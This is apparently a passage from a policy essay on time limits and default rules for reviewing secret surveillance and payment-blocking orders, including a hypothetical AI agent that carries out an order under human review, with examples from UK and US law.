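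In 2020, the coronavirus left Britain with too few judicial commissioners, so the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* gave them nine working days instead of three to decide on urgent warrants. An approved urgent warrant could last 12 working days instead of five. The regulations expired automatically after 12 months, and the current limit for hacking devices, in *Equipment interference*, is again three working days. Any extension of a review deadline for secret orders should also expire automatically on a set date.

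A delayed-notice warrant lets police search a house without telling the owner at the time. The judge must find that immediate notice could, for example, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*. The law first required notice within a "reasonable period", but Congress replaced this with a 30-day limit in 2006, according to a note in govinfo's *Issuance of search warrant; contents*. Renewals can lengthen the delay without any change in the law.

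According to U.S. Courts figures for 2023, judges set the delay at the 30-day limit in 65% of the warrants they granted and at the 90-day limit in 75% of extensions. In the Southern District of California, 1,181 of 1,853 requests were for extensions, compared with 71 of 1,281 in the Southern District of New York. Many investigations may need the extra time, but the difference suggests that local habit also affects how often extensions are requested. These extensions are at least recorded, because police must show each time why they still need the delay, and the courts report yearly totals to Congress.

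Other delays grow because nobody keeps track of them. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge whose complaint led to the AUDIT design, counted 3,886 surveillance orders that his colleagues in Houston had sealed "until further order" between 1995 and 2007. In 2008, 99.8% were still sealed, though no judge had decided that they should stay secret permanently. As Frankle and colleagues describe his argument, a person who wants to know whether the police watched her must discover that a sealed order exists, confirm that the seal has expired and ask the right courthouse for the document. The company that handed over the data saves money by cooperating, and the police have no reason to complain about an order they wanted. A seal that lasts until somebody asks will usually last indefinitely. AUDIT would publish each seal's end date. For secret orders, software should also notify the reviewing body when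 that date arrives.

Funding also affects delays. IPCO expected a budget cut of about 4% for 2025/26, although applications for communications data, such as records of who called whom, had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. The office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions. Public authorities were also putting more pressure on IPCO's staff by marking more of these applications as Priority 2, a grade intended for urgent operational needs. An official could delay review of a secret order by helping to create a backlog.

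Evidence disappears while review is delayed. Suppose a reviewer of the payments order needs the bank file, the informant's handler and the agent's own logs, and each has a 95% chance per year of remaining available. The chance that all three are still available is about 86% after one year and 46% after five. The supplier may also withdraw the version of the model that carried out the order. To preserve recordings, US wiretap law requires investigators to give them to the judge as soon as the order expires. The judge has them sealed and kept for ten years, and prosecutors who want to use a recording without a seal must explain why the seal is missing.

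A long delay may also outlast the government that gave the order. New ministers have less reason to protect their predecessors, which can help a reviewer. But they may select only the records that embarrass their opponents, and former officials may no longer have access to the files they need to defend themselves. Reviewers should therefore open records on dates fixed in advance and, if possible, examine every outstanding order before a change of government.

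### What happens when nobody reviews in time

A missed review should suspend the order by default, as happens with emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance after seven days. The ministry then has a reason to answer questions quickly. If the order stayed in force, the ministry would benefit from withholding papers and underfunding the reviewers.

Suspending the payments order is also risky, because a released payment may be used to buy the rifles before anyone can block it again. The agent could instead release payments to ordinary suppliers at once and hold only the money for the port agent. A duty judge would then have 48 hours to decide whether to keep holding it. If the judge made no decision in that time, the agent would release that money too. Otherwise, the official could extend the block indefinitely by making the judge hard to reach.

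Suspension also lets reviewers end an order by doing nothing, so an ally of the arms dealer on the reviewing body might lose a file on purpose. The scheme should assign each record to a named reviewer and pass it to a second one when half the available time has passed.

The following defaults would cover the other common cases:

| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| The official withholds a document the reviewer has asked for | The clock keeps running, and the order is suspended on the latest safe date |
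| The official wants to extend the order | A new rationale goes to the reviewer who handled the first one, and she must approve it before the extension starts |
| The official wants a longer disclosure delay | The reviewer may grant a fixed extension for stated reasons, no longer than the previous one |
| A seal expires and nobody asks for the record | The reviewing body publishes an edited version within 90 days or states publicly that it has refused |
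| Reviewers miss several deadlines in a month | The gateway lowers the cap on unreviewed orders until they catch up |

Sending extensions back to the same reviewer has a precedent in US foreign-intelligence law. Since 2024, the judge who issued a surveillance order against an American must normally also decide whether to extend it, according to govinfo. This makes it harder to get a second approval from someone who does not know that the first rationale included a promise of results by a certain date. In the payments case, the reviewer who read on 3 March that the last instalment was due on 10 March would know to ask on 13 March whether the firm had tried to pay it.
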